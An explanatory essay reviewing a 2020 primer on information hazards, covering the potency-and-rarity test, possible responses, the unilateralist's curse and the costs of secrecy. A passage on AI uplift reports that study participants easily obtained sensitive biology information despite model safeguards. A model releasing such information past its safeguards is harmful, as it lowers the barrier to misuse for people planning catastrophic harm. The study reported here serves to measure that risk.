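# Convergence Analysis's 2020 primer on information hazards

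## What the primer is, who wrote it and why it asks researchers to care

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a standard example. People who study global catastrophes often use the term, and on 23 February 2020 the research group Convergence Analysis published a practical guide for them, *Information hazards: Why you should care and what you can do*. The guide first argues for taking such hazards seriously. It then gives a quick test for deciding when a piece of information deserves concern and a list of possible responses, from publishing as normal to destroying one's own notes.

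The primer appeared on LessWrong, the discussion forum of the "rationalist" community, which is strongly interested in good reasoning and the risks of advanced technology. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain wrote it, working from an earlier post by Shovelain and Andrés Gómez Emilsson. David Kristoffersson, who ran Convergence with Shovelain, commented on drafts, as did Aaron Gertler and Will Bradshaw.

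The primer is easy to confuse with a companion piece by Aird, Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, which explains the concept and leaves how to handle such hazards for later. The companion appeared first on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money), and then on LessWrong. The primer seems never to have been posted on the EA Forum. When it came out, Convergence Analysis commented under the companion to tell EA Forum readers that the new post was "over on LessWrong", and that most of the group's posts on the topic would go there too.

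Convergence was tiny at the time. It began in 2017, as Convergence Analysis later recounted, as a collaboration between Kristoffersson and Shovelain on strategy for reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent disaster. In 2020 those two were its only full-time members, and Aird worked for it part-time in the first half of the year. (The group has since turned to AI governance and had a team of nine by 2024, according to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*.)

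The primer belongs to a "sequence", LessWrong's word for a set of posts meant to be read in order. Convergence Analysis' *Information hazards and downside risks* lists the series' aims as clarifying those two concepts, showing how they relate, suggesting rules of thumb for handling both, and looking at related problems such as how ideas change as people pass them on. Four of the posts came out on LessWrong within eight days in February 2020, and the primer was the third of these.

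A downside risk is a possible negative effect of an action that is good, or meant to be good, overall. Downside risks and information hazards overlap, but each can occur without the other. An AI safety researcher whose paper also helps others build more powerful unsafe systems creates both. A charitable project that draws money away from better projects carries a downside risk but involves no dangerous information. An engineer who gives an army a weapon design creates an information hazard, but it is hardly a downside risk because the engineer intends the harm. The primer's readers mostly face risks that are of both kinds, because they mean well and produce information.

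### Bostrom's concept and the usual misreadings

The primer takes its definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from "the dissemination or the potential dissemination of (true) information" that may do harm or equip some agent to do it. He began by observing that almost everyone favours knowledge over ignorance in general but accepts plenty of exceptions. Courts shield jurors from some facts, for example, and drug trials conceal who is taking the placebo. He then catalogued the ways true information can cause harm, sorting them first by how the information travels and then by the sort of damage it does. The primer borrows only three entries from the resulting long table.

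A data hazard comes from specific, detailed information, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, for example, may be enough for a capable team to work out the rest. Bostrom added that sometimes it is enough to learn that somebody else has succeeded. Leaving the technical details out of a publication therefore addresses the data hazard but not the idea hazard.

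Attention hazards are less intuitive because the ideas or data involved are already known somewhere. The risk comes from drawing attention to them. Bostrom reasoned that a person who wants to do harm has countless ways to go about it, most of them poor, so anyone who points to the few good ones has done part of the searching for him. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Defenders' findings become more useful to an enemy as the defenders get better at identifying their own worst weaknesses.

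Aird wrote the companion piece partly because people who used the term "information hazard" had often not read Bostrom's 34-page paper, and some of them used the term wrongly. One confusion is over whether it covers false information. False information also does harm, often more obviously (a report that a carcinogenic drug is safe, for instance), but Bostrom excluded it. He also excluded commands, because a dictator who orders an invasion causes harm by speaking but doesn't inform anyone of a dangerous fact.

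Information hazards can harm people other than those who have the information, though some writers use the term only for knowledge that injures the person who has it. Aird liked "knowledge hazard" or "direct information hazard" as a name for this narrower class. Bostrom's mildest example is the spoiler, which ruins a film for the person who hears it. Such cases are a small part of the subject. In the cases that worry Convergence, the knower may be unharmed or may suffer only along with everyone else.

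The word "risk" means that somebody who publishes on a technology that looks dangerous has created an information hazard even if the danger later proves imaginary, just as a driver risks crashing on a journey that ends uneventfully. This could make the concept too broad, since almost any research might conceivably lead to something bad. Aird, who credited Kristoffersson with prompting the idea, therefore used "potential information hazard" for cases where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm but the possibility is worth bearing in mind. He thought it unhelpful to label all of biology hazardous. One reader on the EA Forum, who had wondered whether all basic research would count and make the concept "rather vacuous", welcomed the distinction and suggested also trying to quantify how far a piece of research is from any concrete danger.

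Comments on the LessWrong copy also addressed two points that the companion had left vague. One commenter suggested that whether something is an information hazard depends on its audience, since knowledge of how to improve health may also be knowledge of how to damage it. Aird replied for Convergence Analysis that the term covers a risk of *some* notable harm and implies nothing about the balance of harm and benefit. A finding can therefore be an information hazard and still be well worth publishing, so applying the primer's label raises the question of what to do without answering it.

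The same commenter asked whether several ideas could be harmless separately but dangerous together. Aird agreed, in a sense, and gave the example of early nuclear physics, some of which would probably have done only good without later discoveries. But he preferred to say that the early work was already a hazard, because those later discoveries might be made. That is consistent with the definition, but it is in tension with his advice against labelling whole fields. Few physicists of the time could have named the specific harm, so by his own terminology their work would have been only potentially hazardous.

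### The argument for caring

Bostrom showed that true information can do harm. Aird and Shovelain wanted to persuade people that it might do enough harm that they should change how they work. Their argument has three premises.

The primer argues that an existential catastrophe, if one happens, is more likely to have a human cause than a natural one, and that the likeliest human cause may be the consequences of new technology. It adds that technology depends on information. People cannot build something until someone has worked out how, and a technology's effects also depend on who learns about it and what they learn. Information is also very hard to take back. It can be forgotten or become obscure, but nobody can undo its discovery or the act of sharing it. Releasing information is therefore a fairly irreversible decision whose effects may last a very long time.

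On this last point they also refer the reader to the unilateralist's curse, in which an act is more likely to happen than a group's pooled judgement would warrant because any one member can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories find the same dangerous result and nine decide to keep quiet. The tenth publishes, perhaps only because it has underestimated the danger, and the result becomes public despite the caution of the other nine.

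Aird and Shovelain therefore concluded that information hazards could, in the worst cases, substantially increase existential risk. They also wrote that, in some situations, developing or sharing a piece of information could do more expected harm than all the good the person can expect to do in the rest of their life. "Expected" here means weighted by probability. If a published method has one chance in a hundred thousand of leading to a pandemic that kills ten million people, its expected toll is a hundred deaths. That is a lot for one person's good works to offset, even though the pandemic will almost certainly never happen. Cases of that size are presumably rare. Aird and Shovelain believed that hazards that are very large, but don't outweigh everything else a person does, would be much more common.

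On their view, avoiding such disclosures can therefore matter as much as the more usual ways of doing good. They would also deny any relevant moral difference between having a positive impact and reducing a negative one. Many people would disagree, but the argument does not depend on this claim, because anyone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help has, if anything, more reason to be careful.

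The premises of the case for caution are plausible and suitably hedged, but they also support sharing information, since vaccines and safeguards depend on it just as weapons do. The commenter who questioned Aird under the companion piece made a similar point: concealing the evidence of a coming catastrophe could prevent people from averting it, and once a dangerous technology exists, slowing research may only delay the remedy. On balance, the case for caution is still stronger, because a researcher can publish a withheld result later but cannot make a published one secret again. But waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people may die in the meantime if the result was a warning or part of a cure.

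The premises also don't establish the claim about individuals. Technology depends on information in general, but it does not follow that it depends on what one person posts, since the same result may already be in a dozen journals. Aird and Shovelain were aware of this, which is why their test includes counterfactual rarity (roughly, how few others have the information or soon will) as well as potency (how large its effects could be).

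The primer gives no estimate of how often information hazards arise. Aird and Shovelain support their claim of very large harms with examples like Bostrom's, but Bostrom expressly declined to judge how common or serious such harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. The examples establish that a single disclosure could matter enormously. Aird and Shovelain present it as their own judgement that a working researcher has a fair chance of having to decide about such a disclosure.

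### Who should care, and how much

They did not think many people would ever come up with information that threatens the world. They wrote for people who research advanced technologies or catastrophic risks, or who often think about them, and they suspected that such people are unusually common in the effective altruist and rationalist communities. Given the stakes, even a small chance of making a dangerous discovery could justify spending some hours learning about the subject. Many more people will produce information that is somewhat risky but not catastrophic.

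People can also do harm without discovering anything, and far more people are in a position to spread a dangerous idea than to originate one. Convergence Analysis gives the example of somebody who reads about a technology in academic journals and warns national security officials, who would not have read the journals themselves. The warning draws the officials' attention to the technology in a way the person didn't intend, and makes it more likely to become a weapon. This is an attention hazard, and people who work on catastrophic risks are especially prone to creating one because their job is to point out dangers. Bostrom had likewise acknowledged that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, since a person who has a good idea will be tempted to share it, although he liked to believe that such work helps on balance.

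Aird and Shovelain added that people who wish to do harm may not be especially clever or inventive. Researchers may therefore be wrong to assume that any idea that came to them easily must have occurred to every terrorist long ago.

Although all of this could easily make a conscientious person afraid to speak, the primer calls constant worry about information hazards "paralyzing and unnecessary". It would also be counterproductive, because developing and sharing information so often does a great deal of good. A biologist who weighed catastrophic risks before sending each email would have little time for research, including research that prevents epidemics. In the companion piece, Aird had promised something more nuanced than "Always pursue truth!" or "Never risk it!" For that, a busy researcher needs a quick way to identify the few pieces of information that call for real thought.

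## Deciding whether a piece of information needs thought

Convergence Analysis proposed a short series of questions, which a researcher answers in this order:

1. Does the information concern advanced technologies or catastrophic risks? If not, don't worry about it.
2. Is it potent, meaning that its effects could be large? If not, develop or share it as normal.
3. Is it counterfactually rare, meaning that few people already have it or would soon get it anyway? If not, consider implementation-related responses, which reduce the harm by some means other than controlling the information. If it is rare, think further about how hazardous it might be, and consider information-related responses, which prevent or shape the development or spread of the information itself.

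Nobody finishes the test knowing that a piece of information is dangerous. The last branch only tells the researcher to start thinking.

The first question restricts the test to the readers Aird and Shovelain had in mind, so plenty of harmful information falls outside it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), the Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe describe a man who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Owners had no cheap remedy. His paper was an information hazard by Bostrom's definition, but it concerned neither an advanced technology nor a catastrophe, so the test's result would have been "Don't worry." Aird and Shovelain thought other groups could use a modified version of their ideas. "Don't worry" at this step means that the harm is too small for their purposes, though it may still matter to the building's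 owner.

### Potency and rarity

Potency depends on how many people the information may affect, how strongly it affects each of them and how long the effects last. Aird and Shovelain give the fact that nuclear weapons are possible as an example of extremely potent information, and contrast it with what somebody had for breakfast. They set no threshold for "high" potency, so researchers have to use their own judgement.

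Rarity depends on how much specialised knowledge a person needs to arrive at the information, how counterintuitive it is, and what incentives people have to develop and share it. Rarity also depends on how common similar information is. A new method is not rare in this sense if an older one gives people the same power.

The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is potent but no longer rare. Hiding it would achieve nothing, because the obstacle to building a bomb is now getting the materials. Aird and Shovelain therefore recommend working on implementation, for example by controlling access to nuclear materials or building norms against making the weapons. Knowledge of a new way to engineer a virus would be potent and rare, so a researcher might avoid the work altogether or press for someone to review such projects before they begin.

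Potency measures the size of an effect, whether good or bad, so the same questions work for beneficial information. The number of marbles in a jar needs no further thought. Knowledge of the value of handwashing is highly potent but widespread, so providing clean water would help many communities more than repeating the advice. Knowledge of a cure for cancer would be potent and rare, and the right response would be to do the research or to tell more doctors and patients. Many findings could do both good and harm, and a researcher who has one should apply the questions to both the possible benefits and the possible harms.

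### A worked case

In an invented example, a researcher finds a shortcut that reduces the computation needed for some task. If the task is drawing up her department's seminar timetable, she can post the shortcut at once, because it has nothing to do with advanced technology or catastrophe.

Suppose instead that the task is training large AI models. A shortcut that saves half a per cent of the cost has low potency, so she publishes as normal, even if nobody else would have found it for years. A shortcut that cuts the cost to a tenth has high potency, because many more groups could afford to build powerful systems, including groups that would skip safety testing.

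She then has to ask how rare the information is. If three other laboratories have already described the same shortcut, staying silent would achieve little, and she would do better to help develop safety checks for cheaply trained models. If she finds no sign that anyone else is close, she has reached the last branch, where she should think before publishing. In the meantime, she might show the result only to a few colleagues she trusts.

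Aird and Shovelain give no formula, but made-up numbers can illustrate how potency and rarity combine. Suppose misuse of the tenfold shortcut would do 100 units of harm a year once it was public. If another group is going to publish it in three months, her paper adds three months of harm, or 25 units. If nobody else would find it for five years, her paper adds 500. The half-per-cent shortcut might do 1 unit of harm a year, so even a five-year lead adds only 5. A researcher who finds that potency is low can therefore stop there without asking about rarity.

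A test made of two yes-or-no questions can overlook information so potent that even a short head start deserves thought. By the same arithmetic, information that would do 10,000 units of harm a year adds about 830 units if it comes out one month early, which is more than the rare shortcut adds in five years. A researcher who followed the test would still class it as not rare and turn to implementation.

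The primer also gives two different rules for when to stop. In their closing summary, Aird and Shovelain wrote that readers need not worry if the answers on potency and rarity are both no, but in the procedure itself, a no on potency is enough. The procedure is the better guide, as the breakfast example shows. What a particular person ate this morning is trivial, but hardly anyone else knows it, so the summary, read literally, would not rule it out as a concern.

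### Rare among whom?

Aird and Shovelain define rarity by a number of people but don't specify which people to count. This is a problem for their own example of an attention hazard, the warning to national security officials about a technology already described in journals. Thousands of scientists may have read the journal articles. Anyone who counts them will conclude that the information isn't rare, and the test will then give no reason to hold back the warning.

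Counting only the people the disclosure would reach fixes much of this problem. Few of the officials know about the technology, so the information is rare among them, and the person with the warning has a reason to think before sharing it. The count must also include people who would hear of it second-hand, since officials write memos and talk to colleagues.

Even then, the repair is incomplete, because drawing attention to facts can be hazardous when the audience already knows them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful and went on to develop its own. Much later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to begin a programme. Both already knew that diseases kill people, but they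 learned that well-informed opponents took the weapon seriously. A researcher who judges information by its rarity will catch such cases only by treating the opponents' judgement as a separate piece of information and asking how many of the audience already know it.

In a footnote, Aird and Shovelain suggest another safeguard, which is to compare the information with the types of hazard that Bostrom and others have described and ask whether it could do harm in any of those ways. Someone who remembered attention hazards would probably notice the hazard in the journal example, so this check should have been part of the test itself.

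The biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis has raised a related objection, that bad actors may miss what experts find obvious. Lewis and colleagues argue that easily discovered information can circulate fairly safely if the main worry is a few highly sophisticated adversaries, who probably have it already or soon will. But if the worry is a large number of unsophisticated adversaries, publicising even an easy insight can be risky, since many of them would never have reached it on their own. "A typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind," Lewis wrote in a forum comment excerpted by the organisation Nonlinear. Aird and Shovelain had made much the same point about malicious people, but did not build it into their account of rarity.

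A dispute over mousepox shows how much the rarity of information depends on the population considered. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse numbers reported that an altered mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice, which raised fears about smallpox. Another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable. If so, the information was not very rare among specialists, but a would-be terrorist might still not have predicted it.

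Nonlinear's reading guide warns researchers against assuming that others know what they know. Information that anyone could find may still be unknown in practice. Florian Dorner, commenting on the guide, added that knowledge can be more or less public, and that a blanket exemption for public knowledge would make disclosures too easy to rationalise.

These objections are convincing, but they can be taken too far. If researchers measured rarity by what the least informed person who might want to do harm knows, almost everything potent would count as rare and the test would no longer save them any time. It makes more sense to measure it by what is known to the people who could use the information.

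### Attackers, defenders and the rest of the field

Shevlane and Dafoe provide a way to do that. Aird and Shovelain read their paper only after writing the primer, and noted that its "counterfactual possession" is similar to the primer's "counterfactual rarity". Shevlane and Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether publishing a piece of research would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse. They mostly leave out accidents, and they leave out the wider benefits of science, so they treat the answer as only one input to the decision to publish.

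The first consideration is counterfactual possession, the chance that attackers would discover the knowledge independently or get it from one another. The next is whether attackers could understand and apply what they read. They may not follow the scientific literature, or may lack the money and skills needed to use the research. Sometimes they can also use defensive knowledge for their own purposes, as when knowing the design of a detection system helps them evade it.

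Publication therefore helps some people much more than others. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. In the invented case, the largest AI companies would probably find the tenfold shortcut themselves, and a hobbyist could not afford to train a large model even at a tenth of the price, but a medium-sized company or a well-funded criminal group might gain a great deal. Who benefits also depends on the form of the release. A written explanation is most useful to skilled readers, code helps less skilled ones, and a finished model helps people who could never have paid to train it.

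The framework's next questions concern defenders, whom the primer's test omits. They cover whether defenders would have learned of the problem anyway, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. The answers favor sharing information about software flaws, because a developer can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. They weigh against sharing nuclear engineering details, since a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

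Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication has less security value in AI than in computer security, and that it would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no software update can remove.

The test leaves out defenders, but this is not a serious fault because its only purpose is to help people decide when to think. A researcher with a fixable software flaw and one with a weapon design might both reach the last branch, and both should. But they should then come to different conclusions, and the primer's two factors don't explain why. Shevlane and Dafoe's questions are a good way to do the further thinking that Aird and Shovelain ask for.

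The two approaches conflict over findings that somebody else is about to publish. Under the primer's test, such a finding is less rare. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude that consideration and have researchers ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Without that rule, five laboratories could each publish because the other four will, even though all five might have preferred to keep the result quiet. But if a rival's paper is already being printed, withholding one's own delays the harm by a few days at most. The primer's approach seems right when nothing can change what the others do, and Shevlane and Dafoe's when the others are still deciding and are reasoning in the same way.

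### AI and the supply of expert knowledge

Estimates of rarity also go out of date, and AI systems are making specialist knowledge much easier to get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices difficult computer-based problems, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. They beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a model first outscored biology PhD holders on the institute's questions in 2024, and the best models have since scored far above them.

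Knowing how to do something is different from being able to do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory for eight weeks with or without AI. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without. The difference was not significant, though the AI group tended to get further through the steps. Bad advice partly explains the result. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' records with other researchers and found that the 2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

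A trial of hacking skills had a similar result. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI helped people complete whole attacks, but it did help novices get started.

People who maintain software have more direct evidence on rarity. Someone who finds a security flaw usually keeps it secret for an agreed period while the developers write a fix. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list that independent groups using AI were now reporting the same flaws within that period. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once. These are the impressions of two developers, and software flaws are unusually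 easy to rediscover because everyone can search the same public code with the same tools.

Most of this evidence lowers the estimate a researcher would make of a finding's rarity. The primer gives the need for specialised knowledge as one reason to think a finding rare, and a novice with an AI model can now get much of that knowledge. Other people are also likely to reach the same result sooner. But this does not make publication safer to the same degree, because AI also helps people use what they read. Bagnall points out, for example, that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a published fix. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, both edges of the Goldilocks zone move down, as less capable people can discover the knowledge for themselves and still less capable people can apply it. People also mostly use models to answer questions they have already thought of, so an idea that would occur to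 few people may stay rare. Attention hazards have probably become more serious since 2020, because a person who picks up such an idea can now get further with it.

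## Choosing what to do with hazardous information

The primer lists eleven responses for a researcher whose finding is both potent and rare. Nine act on the information itself, and Aird and Shovelain ordered these roughly from mildest to most drastic. They thought the other two could count as either information-related or implementation-related. A researcher can combine responses, and can often start cautiously and become more open later.

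### The eleven responses

The mildest response is to develop or share the information as normal, because on reflection the benefits outweigh the risks. That judgement can go out of date. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome in *Bioinfohazards*, a guide to discussing biological risks. Putting the genome online wasn't particularly dangerous at the time, because nobody could yet build such an organism from scratch, but DNA synthesis later became cheap.

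A more cautious researcher can develop the information without sharing it yet. This keeps the decision open, but the researcher now has the dangerous knowledge and may later decide to share it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

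Another response is to think longer about the risks, either before going on or while the work continues. If the work continues, the answer may come too late. Thinking hard about misuse can also produce new hazards. Nonlinear's guide includes a plea from the biologist Kevin Esvelt not to try to invent new catastrophic threats. Florian Dorner objected that if only malicious people thought about such things, everyone else could have massive blind spots. A reasonable compromise is to study how one's own findings could do harm without searching for more dangerous ones.

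Researchers can also frame the information so that it is less likely to reach or inspire the wrong people, for example by publishing in an obscure subfield's journal. But others may drop that framing when they repeat the information. In Crawford and colleagues' hypothetical example, a scientist finds a way to make a disease pass from guinea pigs to humans and asks a journalist to warn pet owners. The journalist, wanting to give proper credit, also spreads the scientist's methods.

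Sharing only part of the information, such as a result without its method, fails if readers can reconstruct the rest. Aird and Shovelain advise thinking carefully about this risk before sharing, but a researcher cannot know what pieces other people already have. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and none had revealed it. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it.

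The next option is to share the information with only some people, who can advise on the danger or start building defences, but any of them may leak it.

If the risks are high enough, the researcher can drop the work or never share the result. But other people may then go ahead without knowing what she knew. Crawford and colleagues imagine that an academic withholds a paper about a bacterium that often escapes from laboratories, and researchers elsewhere then handle it with lax containment.

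She might go further and monitor whether others are developing or spreading the information. If they are, she could warn them, inform the authorities or try to make the information harder to use. But her enquiries may reveal what she is worried about, and someone who was not close to discovering the information may start looking for it.

The most drastic response is to make others less likely to find the idea, for instance by deleting research notes or steering people away from the books and concepts that led to it. But anyone who later has to build a defence can't use deleted notes. One commenter under the primer suggested promoting ideas that make the hazard seem ridiculous, and speculated that the US government might be using stories about aliens to hide advanced aircraft. Promoting such ideas would be deceptive, and anyone who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust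 the researcher's next warning.

The two borderline responses are developing countermeasures and improving the groups that might discover or use the information. A countermeasure such as a vaccine reduces the harm no matter who has the information, but a good one may not exist, and work on it can reveal the threat. SecureDNA, a project to screen orders for synthetic DNA, aims to avoid revealing threats in this way. According to Nonlinear, its goal is for only the discoverers of a hazard, and perhaps a couple of other experts, to know that anyone considers it hazardous.

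Improving a group means making its members more altruistic or more capable. This is slow, and greater capability can do harm as well as good, because a laboratory that becomes more skilled without becoming more careful is more dangerous.

### Asking other people first

A researcher who decides alone may be wrong, and the unilateralist's curse makes individual mistakes more serious. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone wants to act for the common good, but each person estimates the value of an act with some random error. Suppose releasing a finding would do more harm than good, and each of *N* people independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which rises with *N*.

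If five people each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly publishing hazardous information, the chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 41%, even if none of them is selfish or unusually careless.

A majority vote would make a mistake much less likely, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time under the same assumptions. But that figure depends on their errors being independent. If all five trained in the same laboratory and share a blind spot, they may all be wrong together, and the vote would help little. Consulting people who think differently is therefore better than consulting several close colleagues.

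Consultation can also make things worse. If the chance of a mistaken release is 10% when one person has the finding, it rises to 41% when she tells four others and each still feels free to publish. She should therefore get them to agree to abide by a joint decision before she tells them the details. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information may itself be the act in dispute, so they also propose remedies that require no discussion. A researcher can imagine how everyone able to release the finding would vote and follow that result, or she can require a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of their model, someone in a group of four should act only if her estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero.

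Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem, that useful findings may be withheld. A forum commenter quoted by Nonlinear advised people to discuss a finding privately with several others and try to reach a consensus before publishing. If each of five people can veto publication, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a useful result too dangerous, there is a 41% chance that somebody blocks it. A majority rule is better when wrongly publishing and wrongly withholding are about equally harmful. A veto makes more sense when publication could be catastrophic and delay would do little harm.

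One objection to deferring to others is that it would have silenced some valuable dissenters. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders. The second reply is more convincing, because the people with access to a secret often have the most to lose from its release, so they should not be the only voters.

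Corey Wood, who researched Nonlinear's guide, asked how a person should decide whom to tell, and whether there might be an access problem. The primer says only to choose people with whom sharing would do more good than harm. Gregory Lewis thinks that in biology the people who matter for reducing a given risk are usually few and known, and he offered in a comment on *Bioinfohazards* to be consulted himself. His offer helps readers of that forum, but a student elsewhere may know nobody suitable, and an expert has little reason to treat a stranger's message as urgent. Private networks also exclude people, which Nonlinear's guide lists as a possible source of bad social dynamics.

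### Widening the circle in stages

Staged sharing means showing information to a small trusted circle first and widening the circle only as the information proves safe. The primer mentions only that a finding shared with a few people can be made public later. A comment under the primer quotes a fuller procedure, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described in the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (2017). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the forecasting site Metaculus, had wondered what to do if the site gave strong evidence that superintelligent AI would arrive within ten years.

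Critch advised against writing a blog post right away about any potentially dangerous idea. He said the discoverer should first find three trusted people who reason well about human extinction, and ask them to think about the consequences and about whom to tell next. They should worry about it together for a few days, then let a slightly larger group look for dangers they missed. The group should keep growing until the idea is clearly harmless or its members understand the danger and have a plan. Critch compared this to how software companies release a new feature to a few users before everyone else.

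Critch thought even a small worry should be enough to start the process. If an idea has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, its discoverer may feel safe ignoring the risk. But if 100 people each release an idea with an independent 1% chance of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. If consultation halved each person's risk, that chance would fall to about 39%, so even quite unreliable checks are valuable when everyone uses them. Critch feared that people would instead leave the worrying to each other, and that nobody would do it.

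The comparison with software is imperfect because an idea, unlike a faulty feature, cannot be withdrawn from people who have heard it. If each person has a 1% chance of leaking the idea, the chance of a leak is about 3% in a group of three and about 26% in a group of thirty. Each expansion of the group should therefore have a reason, such as adding expertise that the existing members lack.

Another commenter under the primer recommended that groups borrow two security practices from governments. The first is operations security, which protects a particular plan until the group has carried it out. *Operations Security (OPSEC)*, an official American guide, lists five steps: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures. The second is the system of rules for classified information, which protects information that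 stays harmful after any particular activity is over.

A new way to engineer a virus would stay dangerous indefinitely, so classification is the better model for it. Operations security would suit a team that has found a software flaw and needs secrecy only until a fix is ready. The commenter conceded that full classification rules are too burdensome for a research group smaller than the Manhattan Project, but thought such groups could adopt parts of them. For example, one person could decide how sensitive each document is, and everyone could handle documents at the same level in the same way. Members then wouldn't have to make a new judgement about every email.

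### What secrecy costs

Most of the responses in the primer involve some secrecy. The primer says researchers should weigh risks against benefits but doesn't describe the drawbacks of secrecy in any detail.

One drawback of secrecy is the loss of outside criticism. In *The Weapon of Openness*, which discusses secret military research, Dartmouth engineering professor Kantrowitz (1989) distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect. Scientists who work in the open can attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. In a secret project, the dispute becomes political, and the people with more influence tend to win. Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy lets people hide waste and misconduct, which spread as others see people getting away with them. He accepted that secrecy can work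 in an emergency, when a new organisation may not yet tolerate such abuses.

Will Bradshaw, who had commented on drafts of the primer, found this plausible but noted in *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* that Kantrowitz gave few examples, and that private companies develop products in secret without failing in the way he described. Lewis replied that secret organisations such as the US National Security Agency have lasted for decades without obviously getting worse, and that nuclear scientists' early discretion may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead. The two agreed that the main uncertainty was whether secrecy's harm grows over time. If it stays roughly constant, a secret can be worth keeping for as long as its benefits last.

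A researcher who withholds one result for six months is unlikely to corrupt an institution, but she may be wrong that the result is dangerous, and nobody who hasn't seen it can correct her. Openness can also expose dangers that the people doing the work have missed. Crawford and colleagues describe a graduate student in the early 1970s who mentioned that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. An outsider who heard about it reminded her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus made human cells in culture look like tumour cells, a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause such research until they could settle safety rules together, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

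Secrecy can also isolate teams. A company might carry out a series of laboratory steps for a private customer, with each worker seeing only one harmless-looking step, and produce something dangerous without any of them realising it. Secrecy discourages newcomers by making it harder for them to get information, funding and mentors. Crawford and colleagues imagine a talented biology graduate who sees no serious discussion of catastrophic biological risks among effective altruists, concludes they don't care, and takes her skills elsewhere.

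Lewis disagreed with them about the cause of discretion in biosecurity. He thought it often had little to do with information hazards, because the field is politically delicate and an inexperienced person can easily alienate officials whose support it needs. Even so, several of the biosecurity experts interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* favoured more openness. One wanted to limit secrecy so that people could solve problems better, and another wanted more open discussion of threats to help reduce them.

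People who keep secrets also find it harder to persuade others. A researcher who warns of a danger she won't describe is asking for trust that her listeners may have little reason to give. *Security Classification of Information* describes the same difficulty in government, where officials claim inside knowledge and expect citizens to accept their decisions. This can undermine the government's credibility and efficiency.

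Finally, trying to suppress information can draw attention to it. This is called the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to have a photograph of her house removed from a public website made the photograph famous. *Exploring the Streisand Effect* (Bradshaw, 2020) gives three reasons for it: a fight over censorship is itself interesting, the censor's effort suggests that the information is worth having, and people resent being forbidden to know something.

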